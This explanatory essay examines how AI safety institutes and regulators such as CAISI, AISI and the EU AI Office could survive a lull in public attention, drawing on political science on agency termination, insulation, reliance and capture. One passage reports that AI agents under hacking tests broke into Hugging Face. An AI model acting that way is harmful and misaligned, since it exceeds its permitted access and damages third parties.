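# How AI safety institutes and regulators can be designed to outlast a loss of public attention

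## AI safety bodies and what a loss of attention does to them

An AI safety body is a public institute or regulator that tests, sets standards for or supervises advanced AI systems. Governments founded the first ones in 2023, when AI safety was in the headlines, and have added more since. An attention lull is a period of a year or more in which the public, the press and politicians lose interest in a risk that has not gone away. Antipoverty and environmental agencies went through such lulls decades ago. AI safety bodies mostly have yet to face one, and its effect on them will depend largely on what kind of body each government has built.

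The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its NIST web page still uses the old abbreviation in places. Its staff test commercial models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and work with industry on voluntary standards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff who study what advanced models can do and how well safeguards hold. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose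 AI models under the EU's AI Act.

CAISI and AISI are testing institutes that rely on developers' consent. NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be more open and offered AISI's help with evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that can compel developers to hand over information. A developer that refuses breaks the law and risks a fine.

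New York State uses both approaches. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, whose researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state's RAISE Act, by contrast, requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, and from then on to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. This difference could matter a good deal when public attention fades, because a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, whereas a legal duty stands until the legislature repeals it. A regulator still has to enforce that duty, though, and without staff it may be little more effective than testers who lack access.

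### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of how public interest comes and goes in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He argued that attention to most domestic problems follows a regular cycle that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse.

The cycle opens with the *pre-problem stage*, when a bad social condition exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Then a dramatic series of events brings *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*; Downs had in mind the American riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened but confident that government can fix the problem quickly, partly because the public presses politicians to claim that it can. The third stage is *realizing the cost of significant progress*. The public learns that a real solution would take a great deal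 of money and sacrifices from large groups, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements many people like. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams but also take millions of people where they want to go.

That realization slowly turns into a *gradual decline of intense public interest*. Some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually in the stage of alarmed discovery. The last stage is the *post-problem stage*, which Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", in which interest occasionally revives.

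An AI safety body in a lull would be in Downs's post-problem stage, about which he was fairly optimistic. He wrote that the institutions governments create at the height of enthusiasm "almost always persist" and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson set up in 1964 to run the War on Poverty. It still existed when Downs wrote in 1972, although poverty had faded as a public issue. President Richard Nixon tried to dismantle it in 1973 and only partly succeeded. It took a new name in 1974, and in 1981 the Reagan administration closed it as an independent agency and moved what remained into the Department of Health and Human Services. Most of its programmes carried on there, so whether the office persisted depends on whether one counts the programmes or the agency.

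In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, the political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985) used the *United States Government Manual* to code 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the federal government founded, replaced or closed an organization. They sorted the events by policy area and decade, and almost every area had a clear peak. The environment had the sharpest peak, with 67% of its events in the 1970s (a period they extended to mid-1982) and none before the 1960s. Natural resources had the flattest, with 29% in its busiest decade. Organizational activity peaked during the peak of public concern or just after it. In five areas that had peaked in the 1940s or the 1960s, including defense, welfare and education, activity fell after the peak decade but was still on average 66% higher than before it.

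Peters and Hogwood also separated three things that can happen to an organization after its founding. In *maintenance*, it carries on with the same task. In *termination*, the government abolishes it without replacing it. In *succession*, one or more new organizations replace it and deal with similar problems or the same clientele. Succession was the typical outcome. In commerce, where the New Deal of the 1930s had produced a wave of new agencies, successions made up 76% of the events of the 1940s, up from 38% in the previous decade.

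This supports Downs's main point that a burst of attention tends to leave something behind, but makes it less comforting, because what remains often has a different name and design. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that the method misses cases where an organization changes its policy but keeps its structure. Counting foundings and closures also misses an agency that has lost half its staff.

Not every problem goes through the cycle. Downs thought the ones that do tend to hurt a minority far more than the majority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack excitement or have lost it. AI fits the second condition rather well. An Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* found in October 2026 that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society while 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say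 AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. AI is exciting at present, but the excitement may last only as long as the incidents do. The conditions fit human extinction least well, the gravest danger in the poll, which 33% of respondents considered a high risk. Extinction would affect everyone, though nobody has yet experienced it.

### Attention to AI safety since 2023

Political interest in AI safety has already risen, cooled and risen again. The first high point was the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain launched its institute that month, and the United States announced its own at the summit, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page.

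At the successor summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. In June the Commerce Department recast the American institute as CAISI. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reprinted the department's explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this was a succession, and it happened within two years of the institute's founding.

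Public attention to AI safety surged in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in mid-September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. At the end of that month President Donald Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, who signed voluntary safety commitments. On 4 October he announced a White House group on the subject, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported.

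Britain followed some weeks later. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

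Attention is therefore at a peak in December 2026, and these bodies need to prepare for a future lull. The cooler period in 2025 previews that lull only partly, because politicians changed how they talked about safety but AI stayed in the news.

Public attention could fall from its present peak without AI becoming any safer. If progress slows and each new model resembles the last, reporters will have little new to write about, but the models already in use will be as capable as before. A change of government could also reduce attention. In July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham, according to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Another commentator in the same round-up credits his conversion to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI. On that account, two events won over the prime minister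 within four months, and his successor might care about something else. The gap between the parties in YouGov's figures suggests that an election could shift attention in Washington as well, in either direction.

AI safety competes for public attention with war and household bills, as it did in the autumn of 2026. Ipsos polled 1,765 American adults for Reuters just before the midterm elections of 3 November. According to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. Fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February. AI appeared in the nine findings only in connection with data centres, and 42% thought limiting their construction was very important or the most important issue. So concern about AI was widespread at the peak of public attention,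 but there is little sign that AI safety decided many votes. Pressure on public budgets would test that concern more directly, because a small body with few defenders is easy to cut.

Or nothing dramatic may happen for a while. Downs observed that interest in the problems behind the riots dropped sharply once the riots ceased, or at least once television stopped showing them so often. This is awkward for any body whose job is prevention, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a few quiet years mean that its work succeeded or that people had exaggerated the danger.

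AI fits Downs's model badly in one respect. Downs believed that conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, so a fall in interest did limited harm. AISI's letter to Burnham suggests the opposite for AI. The institute, The Straits Times reports, sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If models keep improving while public interest falls, the risk could grow.

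### Five ways to lose a safety body

*Abolition* is the most visible way for an AI safety body to end, because someone has to make the decision openly and answer for it. A legislature repeals the law that created the body, or a minister closes an office that was created without one.

*Starvation of funds* is quieter, because a body's budget can be cut without anyone arguing that its work is unnecessary. The body keeps its name and whatever legal powers it had, but receives too little money to use them.

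*Hollowing out* is the loss of staff, leadership or influence while the body still exists in law. A lack of money can cause it, but a body can also lose its best people because nobody appoints a director or listens to its findings. CAISI shows some of the symptoms even though public attention to AI safety is surging. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the center had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to transfer three of its senior officials. Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, so it is too early to call this a decline. But the case does show that public alarm about AI does not automatically strengthen the body that deals with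 its risks.

In *mission drift*, the body survives, and may even prosper, but another task replaces its original one. A testing institute might move from looking for dangerous abilities in its own country's models to comparing them with foreign rivals, with hardly any change to its organisation chart. Peters and Hogwood mention the US Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its orientation to environmental issues without significantly changing its structure. Many people would welcome that shift, and drift is not always for the worse. Drift in a safety body becomes a loss when nobody else takes over the task the body has dropped.

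*Capture* is the steady bending of a public body's decisions towards the interest of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. It is a different kind of failure because the body can remain well funded, fully staffed and officially devoted to its original task. For example, an institute that lets developers choose which tests it runs and when the results appear could keep publishing evaluations that look the same as before, but it would no longer serve its purpose. Critics of CAISI's new reporting line told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the tech industry. That is a fear about what could happen. Evidence of capture would need a pattern of decisions over time, since industry is sometimes right and one favourable ruling does not prove capture.

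One of the five can lead to another. An institute that has lost its budget may turn to industry for help, or take on whatever task the government of the day will pay for. Detecting them also requires different kinds of evidence. A historian who counts closures will find abolition but miss the other four, so a high survival rate among old agencies is by itself weak evidence of how many still did their work.

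### Laws, budgets and fees

*Insulation* refers to the features that make it harder for current politicians to close, cut or direct a body. Some of these features are legal and some are financial, and outsiders often miss that in the United States a body can have one kind without the other.

An *authorization* is a law that creates a government body or permits spending on it, but does not provide the money. If Congress authorized an AI testing office and up to $50 million a year for it, the office could not hire anyone until Congress also passed an *appropriation*, a law that provides the money, usually for one year. Congress might appropriate $50 million in the first year, $20 million in the third and nothing in the fifth. The authorization would not have changed, so the office would still legally exist in the fifth year, but it would have no money for staff.

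Congress could instead make industry pay. Under a *user fee*, a company pays for a particular service. If the office charges $1 million to test a model, it earns $10 million in a year when developers submit ten models, but only $4 million if they submit four the next year, even though its laboratories and permanent staff may cost just as much. Under an *assessment*, the office divides its running costs among the firms it supervises. If those costs are $50 million and are divided by revenue, a company with 40% of the industry's revenue owes $20 million, even if it releases no models that year. An assessment gives steadier income as long as the law requires firms to pay it, but a tester that depends on voluntary cooperation would have trouble collecting one.

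A *sunset clause* closes a body or ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so legislators have to decide at a time when interest may be low. The charter of Trump's Super Intelligence Force sets a similar limit. It gives the body 120 days to develop recommendations, with the possibility of an extension or a transfer of its work, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Counted from the announcement, that period ends at the start of February 2027.

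In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed it, a later administration could no longer close the center just by reorganizing the Commerce Department. Congress would still need to appropriate the center's budget for the following year.

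## Three views of what keeps a public body alive

Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to close. Scholars of government agencies disagree about how much such protection helps, and they give three different explanations of how a public body survives years when few people care about it.

On the *insulation* view, a body lasts because its founders bind their successors through statute, fixed terms of office and protected funding. Holders of the *reliance* view put less trust in law. They think a body lasts when powerful firms or other agencies depend on its work and would fight to keep it. Holders of the *lightness* view doubt that bodies should be permanent. They think entrenched bodies age, lock in their early mistakes and end up serving industry, so governments should keep safety capacity temporary, renewable and spread over several bodies. These labels are shorthand, and most of the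 scholars below would accept parts of more than one view.

### Insulation: binding the next government

The political scientist Terry Moe set out the reasoning behind insulation in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). He started from the fact that nobody owns public authority. A company that builds a laboratory can keep it for decades, but a coalition of legislators and interest groups that builds an agency controls it only until its opponents win power. They then inherit the agency and its powers, and may use it for their own ends or neglect it.

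Founders who expect this have a reason to give up some of their own control. Suppose a flexible testing office would do ten units of useful work a year under a friendly government and none under a hostile one, while an office with detailed legal duties would do six under either. If the chance of a friendly government is *p*, the flexible office would do 10*p* units a year on average, so its founders should prefer detailed duties whenever *p* is below 0.6. A party confident of staying in power would leave the office flexible. Research that the law professor Rachel Barkow reviews in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) supports this reasoning by showing that groups with weak electoral prospects are more likely to insulate the programmes they care about.

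Moe thought the result was often a clumsy agency. Opponents seldom lose completely in Congress, so they help design the agency they voted against, and they ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy routes to court. Moe called the structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission "a means of political attack and defense" (quoted in *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, adambrown.info's reading notes on his essay). Supporters can damage an agency too. Labour unions burdened the Occupational Safety and Health Administration with awkward mechanisms to force it to act, because they did not trust future governments to do so. Insulation therefore has a drawback from the first day, because rules that stop opponents from steering an agency also stop its supporters from correcting it.

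David Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design*, described the tools that groups use when they fear losing power: fixed terms for appointees, rules on party balance, independence from the president and statutes that spell out what the agency must do. He found that agencies with these protections outlast others, and argued that their policies vary less from one administration to the next. The remaining variation centres on the wishes of Congress, which may be the Congress that passed the law or the current one. An AI safety body that no president can direct could therefore still fade if the current Congress has lost interest.

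Barkow is chiefly concerned with capture. She argues that organised industry has several advantages over the general public. It has the money to watch an agency closely and to challenge any decision it dislikes. It contributes to campaigns and lobbies the legislators who oversee the agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, said that Congress constantly threatened the commission with budget cuts if it regulated aggressively. Many agency heads expect to work in the industry later and do not want enemies there. Firms also tend to hold the information that an agency needs to regulate them.

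That last advantage is large in AI, where a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) knows far more about its unreleased models than any outside tester. A lull in public attention would make the pressure even more one-sided, because the developers' lobbyists would keep working. This is a good reason to build in protection while attention is high.

American law has traditionally protected independent agencies in three ways. The president may dismiss their heads only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. Several commissioners with staggered terms usually share control, often with a limit on how many may belong to one party. And most of these agencies need not send cost-benefit analyses of their rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of the White House. In one report, government auditors examined twelve rules and found that the office's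 reviews had led to significant or material changes in eight of them.

Barkow shows that these protections have many gaps. Officials whom a president cannot lawfully dismiss usually resign if he asks, and the average presidential appointee leaves after about two years anyway. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took about 20 months on average to get majorities from their own parties on independent commissions. A president can often replace a commission's chair sooner, and the chair tends to control its staff and agenda. In 2020, after Barkow wrote, the Supreme Court also struck down the protection from dismissal that Congress had given the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

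Barkow therefore focuses on what she calls *equalizing factors*, which include an agency's source of funding, limits on the jobs its officials may take afterwards, and its ties to other federal agencies and to the states. She adds political tools, such as the ability to produce information that influences the public and to recruit powerful backers. An agency that uses these tools well protects itself by means other than law.

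If the insulation view is right, a loss of public attention should do the most harm to bodies that ministers or presidents created by their own decision. A commission with its own statute, members in mid-term and several years of funding should carry on much the same, even under a government that would never have founded it. The view fits the United States better than Britain. Repealing an American law normally takes both houses of Congress and the president, so a fairly small group can block repeal. In *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (1994), Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that formal structure protects an agency much less in a parliamentary system, where a government with a majority can undo its predecessor's laws. A statute for AISI would force ministers to defend its closure in Parliament, but it would bind them less than a similar law would bind an American president.

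### Reliance: users who would miss it

Some agencies with little formal protection have prevailed over politicians. Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, tried to explain how in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of American executive departments between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when it pursues its own course and politicians go along with it, although they would have preferred something else.

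Carpenter explains an agency's survival by its reputation, meaning what its various audiences believe it can do that others cannot. The agency first develops an unusual skill, which requires staff who stay long enough to learn the work. It proves the skill on a modest task, and the people who benefit tell others. Over time it gains many kinds of supporters across parties and regions. A politician who wants to cut the agency then hears complaints from people who have little else in common. The politician cannot dismiss them as one lobby and may decide that the cut is not worth the fight.

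In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of American drug regulation, Carpenter distinguished four things audiences judge about an agency: whether it performs well, protects people, has technical skill and follows proper procedures. Doing well on one can hurt an agency's reputation on another. An AI testing institute that rushed out a warning about a model might look protective to the public but careless to engineers.

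The theory is hard to test, because an agency that gets its way may simply want what politicians want. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2019) complain that scholars define and measure bureaucratic autonomy so differently that their findings do not build on one another.

Eric Patashnik reached a related conclusion about laws. His *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms that served a broad public at the expense of narrow interests. These reforms face much the same danger as an AI safety body, because after they pass, the public turns to other matters while the groups that lost remain active in Washington. Patashnik found that passing a reform did little to secure it, and that its survival depended on whether it broke up the old alliances and whether firms invested in the new arrangement. Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the way a policy changes what groups want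 from government, which in turn affects whether the policy survives.

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform survived because carriers rebuilt their networks around it and new airlines entered the market. Before long, few companies had much to gain from returning to the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes, was less durable. Hardly anyone had made investments that depended on a simpler tax code, and later Congresses added new tax breaks.

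An AI safety body could acquire defenders in the way that deregulation did. If a developer has built its release schedule around a government test, and its insurers and customers ask for the result, closing the body would cause the developer problems. But if a private laboratory can run an equally trusted test at the same price, nobody has much reason to lobby for the public one. A government tester is harder to replace if it uses something only governments have, such as classified intelligence about how hostile states might misuse a model.

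The size of each user's stake also matters more than the number of users. If closure would cost five developers $20 million each, any one of them might hire a lobbyist. If the same total loss were spread across 100,000 small businesses, at $1,000 each, every business would have reason to leave the lobbying to the others.

A lull in public attention should therefore do little harm to a body whose users already have a lot at stake in its work, whether or not it has a statute. The body is most at risk in its first few years, before anyone depends on it. An institute that spent those years writing reports for ministers would have few supporters once those ministers were replaced.

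But users defend the particular services they use. Developers might fight for a testing service that reassures their customers but keep quiet while a minister closes the team that investigates accidents. Carpenter's emphasis on many kinds of supporters is a partial answer, since no single user can then dictate what the body does. However, frontier AI has only a few large developers, and a body that depends on their support may find it hard to rule against them.

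### Lightness: temporary, renewable and spread out

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described four stages in the life of a regulatory commission. During *gestation*, distress about some abuse builds until reformers win a law, which is often vague after years of compromise. In its *youth*, the commission is keen but inexperienced, and it faces well-organised firms just as the public stops paying attention, believing the problem solved. In *maturity*, its staff grow cautious, settle into routines, avoid conflict and come to treat the industry's health as their own concern. By *old age*, the commission mainly protects existing arrangements, and legislators give it little money because they expect little from it. It may take a scandal or an emergency to start the cycle again.

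Bernstein's scheme overlaps with Downs's cycle of attention but has a more pessimistic ending. Downs expected the institutions that survive into the post-problem stage to keep doing some good. For Bernstein, the loss of public attention is itself a step towards capture, because almost no one except the regulated firms still engages with the agency. Barkow, who supports insulation, repeats Bernstein's finding that an agency may regulate vigorously at first but often becomes closely identified with the industry and dependent on it.

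The economist George Stigler doubted that most regulators serve the public even at first. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give firms benefits they could not get in a market, including subsidies and rules that keep out new competitors. If a rule is worth $100 million to each of five firms and costs 100 million consumers $5 each, the firms will spend heavily to obtain it and hardly any consumer will notice. Stigler's evidence included American states' limits on the weight of trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where railways faced more competition from trucks. If his theory applies to AI, large developers might welcome an expensive safety licence that smaller rivals could not afford.

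The groups with large, concentrated stakes in a body, who defend it on the reliance view, also come to control it on Stigler's. Insulating the body could then make matters worse, because the features that protect it from a hostile president may also block a reformer. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, Nicholas Bagley objects that she largely leaves open what to do about an agency that industry has already captured. Fixing such an agency takes good information and political will, both of which would be especially scarce when public attention is low. Bagley also warns of a very long wait before Congress enacts structural reforms.

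In *Temporary Legislation*, Jacob Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes time and effort. He thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well. Legislators know least about a risk when they first act on it, and alarm may distort their judgment. An expiry date makes them return to the subject with more evidence, and they can experiment in the meantime.

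AI regulation is an obvious candidate for an expiry date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Negotiators settled on that threshold in 2023, and it may be a poor guide to the models of 2030. The European Commission can amend the threshold, so an early mistake can be corrected without an expiry date, but a legislature might also want to reconsider a body's whole task.

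Alexander Hamilton made an early case for regular renewal in *Federalist* 26, where he defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations. He argued that legislators would have to debate the army again and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would use the occasion to warn the public of any danger. For an AI safety body, a renewal date could create a small, scheduled revival of attention during a lull. When the first Congress debated an expiry date for an import tax, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that a permanent law would let the president or a single house block its repeal. On the insulation view, a public body's founders want that obstacle to repeal.

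Renewal debates may not work as Hamilton hoped. Gersen concedes that temporary laws may be easier to pass, and that legislators may examine them less thoroughly when they come up for renewal. Rebecca Kysar goes further in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In the United States, Congress let a ten-year-old ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. In March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law it had passed after the attacks of September 2001.

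Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) models votes on whether to renew temporary laws. It concludes that renewal depends on the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators find that law acceptable, rather than on the temporary policy itself. For a temporary AI safety body, the fallback would often be no body at all. Good work alone may therefore not be enough to save the body when public attention fades, because a key legislator who sees no danger in having none could let even an excellent one lapse. A legislator who fears having none might still renew a body they consider mediocre.

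Spreading the work over several bodies makes any single renewal vote less important. The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opened with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it contains so much duplication. Landau thought reformers who cut duplication from government to save money may remove a similar margin of safety.

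If three institutes test a model independently and each misses a dangerous flaw one time in five, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, or one in 125. Each extra institute divides the chance of a miss by five. Landau drew on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann, and Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes Landau's summary of it: "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability".

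Duplication also helps people notice mistakes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. A lone testing institute comes close to that description, since no other results would exist to contradict its own.

This calculation assumes that the bodies fail independently, but a loss of public attention could disable them all at once. If there is a 10% chance of that happening to all three institutes, the chance that nobody catches the flaw is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or nearly 11%, and a fourth institute would hardly lower it. Three offices that depend on the same Congress therefore protect less than bodies in Washington, London, Brussels and New York State, whose governments are less likely to lose interest at the same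 time. Even then, each body might leave the difficult work to the others.

The lightness view holds that some bodies will close when public attention fades, and that this is tolerable if their staff and methods survive elsewhere and a legislature can revive the work after the next alarm. It also holds that the permanent bodies that remain should move closer to industry. This plan is risky for AI because skilled testers who leave government in a quiet period may not come back, and models could do serious harm before new staff learn the job.

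### Is capture as common as its critics say?

Carpenter and the historian David Moss answered the pessimists in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book they edited. They argued that scholars and commentators often assert capture without proving it. Their standard of proof requires a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards what industry wanted, and evidence that industry intended the change and plausibly caused it. Barkow also admits that it is sometimes hard to tell undue pressure from an agency's own judgment.

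Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where industry has bent regulation so far that the public would be better off without it, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but the public still benefits from having it. An AI institute that delays embarrassing results at developers' request might be weakly captured and still catch flaws that nobody else would find. Closing it would then do harm, so it would be better to repair it. The book's contributors suggest safeguards, including officials whose job is to argue the opposite case inside the agency and advice from independent experts of varied backgrounds.

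They also noticed that firms often want weaker rules, whereas Stigler had stressed rules that keep out competitors. This matters for the lightness view because an industry that wants less oversight would welcome an expiry date that fell in a quiet year. It could then win by persuading legislators to do nothing.

This makes Bernstein's life cycle look more like a danger to guard against than an inevitability, and it weakens the case for giving up on permanent bodies. It doesn't show that capture is rare, because a demanding standard of proof will miss some real cases. In AI, people also disagree about the public interest itself, such as how much delay a small chance of catastrophe justifies.

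### Five questions for the record of older agencies

If the founders Moe describes are right to bind their successors by statute, the statute should do a good deal to keep a body both in existence and at work. On the reliance view, a hostile government will find ways to stop a body without supporters from doing its work, whatever the law requires. Survival rates measure only whether bodies continue to exist. Finding out whether a statute also keeps them working requires evidence of what agencies with statutes did under governments that wanted them gone.

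A similar problem is whether funding promised for several years lasts once the public loses interest. Later legislators can often take the money back, so the useful cases are those in which they had both the power and a motive to do so. If they left it alone, researchers would also want to know whether the promise restrained them or the recipients had become too popular to cut.

Industry fees may make a regulator less dependent on politicians but more dependent on the firms that pay them. Barkow counts the source of funding among her equalizing factors, while anyone persuaded by Stigler would expect those firms to bargain over what their money buys. Comparing a regulator's decisions before and after it began to charge fees would help show which effect is larger.

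A national security mission could bring a body the most powerful users in government, which under the reliance view gives it good odds of survival. But military and intelligence agencies may want something other than the work the body's founders intended, so the mission could either protect safety work or displace it. Budgets and staff numbers can show how much of the original work continued after the body took on the new mission.

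The final question is whether industry's reliance on a body protects it or makes it compliant. Carpenter and Patashnik give reasons to expect firms to defend an agency they depend on, while Bernstein gives reasons to expect them to want something in return. The most informative cases are those in which an agency ruled against its main users when few other people were watching and those users had every opportunity to punish it.

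## Do agencies created by statute last longer?

Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that American agencies Congress created by statute ended at about half the rate of those that presidents or department heads set up on their own authority. This is good statistical support for the insulation view, but it is weaker than it looks, because an agency popular enough to get its own law might have survived without one.

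Researchers measure survival with a *hazard rate*, the chance that an existing body ends in a given year. If the rate were, for illustration, 4% a year, the share of bodies that still existed after 25 years would be 0.96²⁵, or about 36%. At 2% a year, it would be 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. If a statute halved the rate in this way, a body would be much more likely to last 25 years, but about four in ten would still end within that time.

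### How often agencies end

Many scholars used to believe that government agencies hardly ever die. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, tested this by comparing the organisations inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27 (15%) had disappeared by 1973, a hazard rate of roughly 0.3% a year.

Lewis pointed out that this method over-represents durable agencies. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears in neither of Kaufman's two snapshots, so its closure isn't counted. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and these may be more likely to be closed.

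Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual* to follow 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so an average of 3.8% of agencies ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

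The British termination rate looks higher still, at 7.4% a year. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They recorded 420 terminations over a combined 5,713 years of operation.

The two studies define death differently, so their results don't show that British bodies are twice as fragile as American ones. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did a move to another department with everything intact. Greasley and Hanretty also counted mergers, splits and absorptions, reasoning that the public then has to judge a new organisation from scratch. When ministers dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003 and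 gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council, Greasley and Hanretty counted only the first body as dead.

The American AI institute would probably count as having survived its 2025 renaming under Lewis's rule, because it stayed inside NIST. Greasley and Hanretty regard a renaming as a possible break in an organisation's life, so the institute might count as having ended under their approach. Survival rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

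Even a strict rule for when an agency counts as ended groups together very different outcomes. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its jobs and most of its functions. The US Geological Survey carried on as before. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the Survey, so biological research lost far less than mining research did.

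### What a statute adds

Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model to isolate the effect of a statute. The model estimates how much each feature of an agency or its surroundings multiplies the agency's yearly risk of termination, without assuming how that risk changes with age. After he accounted for party control, unemployment, war, whether the agency was meant to be temporary and whether it had its own line in the budget, statutory agencies still had about half the risk of other agencies. Among the 247 agencies for which he had budget figures, statutory agencies had about 40% of the risk of the others.

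He gives two possible reasons. The president can act alone to close an agency created by executive decision, but needs Congress to repeal the law that created a statutory one. Statutory agencies are also better placed to gain supporters on the congressional committees that authorize and fund them. This second reason is as much about reliance as insulation, because the law helps by giving the agency defenders.

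Kaufman, by contrast, found no difference in survival between statutory agencies and others, but he had only 27 agency deaths to compare and could easily have missed a real difference.

A statute offers much less protection when Congress itself is hostile. Congress created the Bureau of Mines by law in 1910, while an interior secretary set up the biological service by order in 1993. The bureau was dismantled more completely, even though it had the stronger legal position.

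The larger difficulty is that a strong coalition may both get an agency's statute passed and keep the agency in existence. Suppose that a statute has no effect on survival, and that 2% of agencies with strong backing end each year, compared with 6% of those with weak backing. If 80% of statutory agencies have strong backing, they end at an average rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8% a year. If only 20% of the other agencies have it, they end at 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2% a year. The difference in backing alone would then make statutory agencies end at about half the rate of the others.

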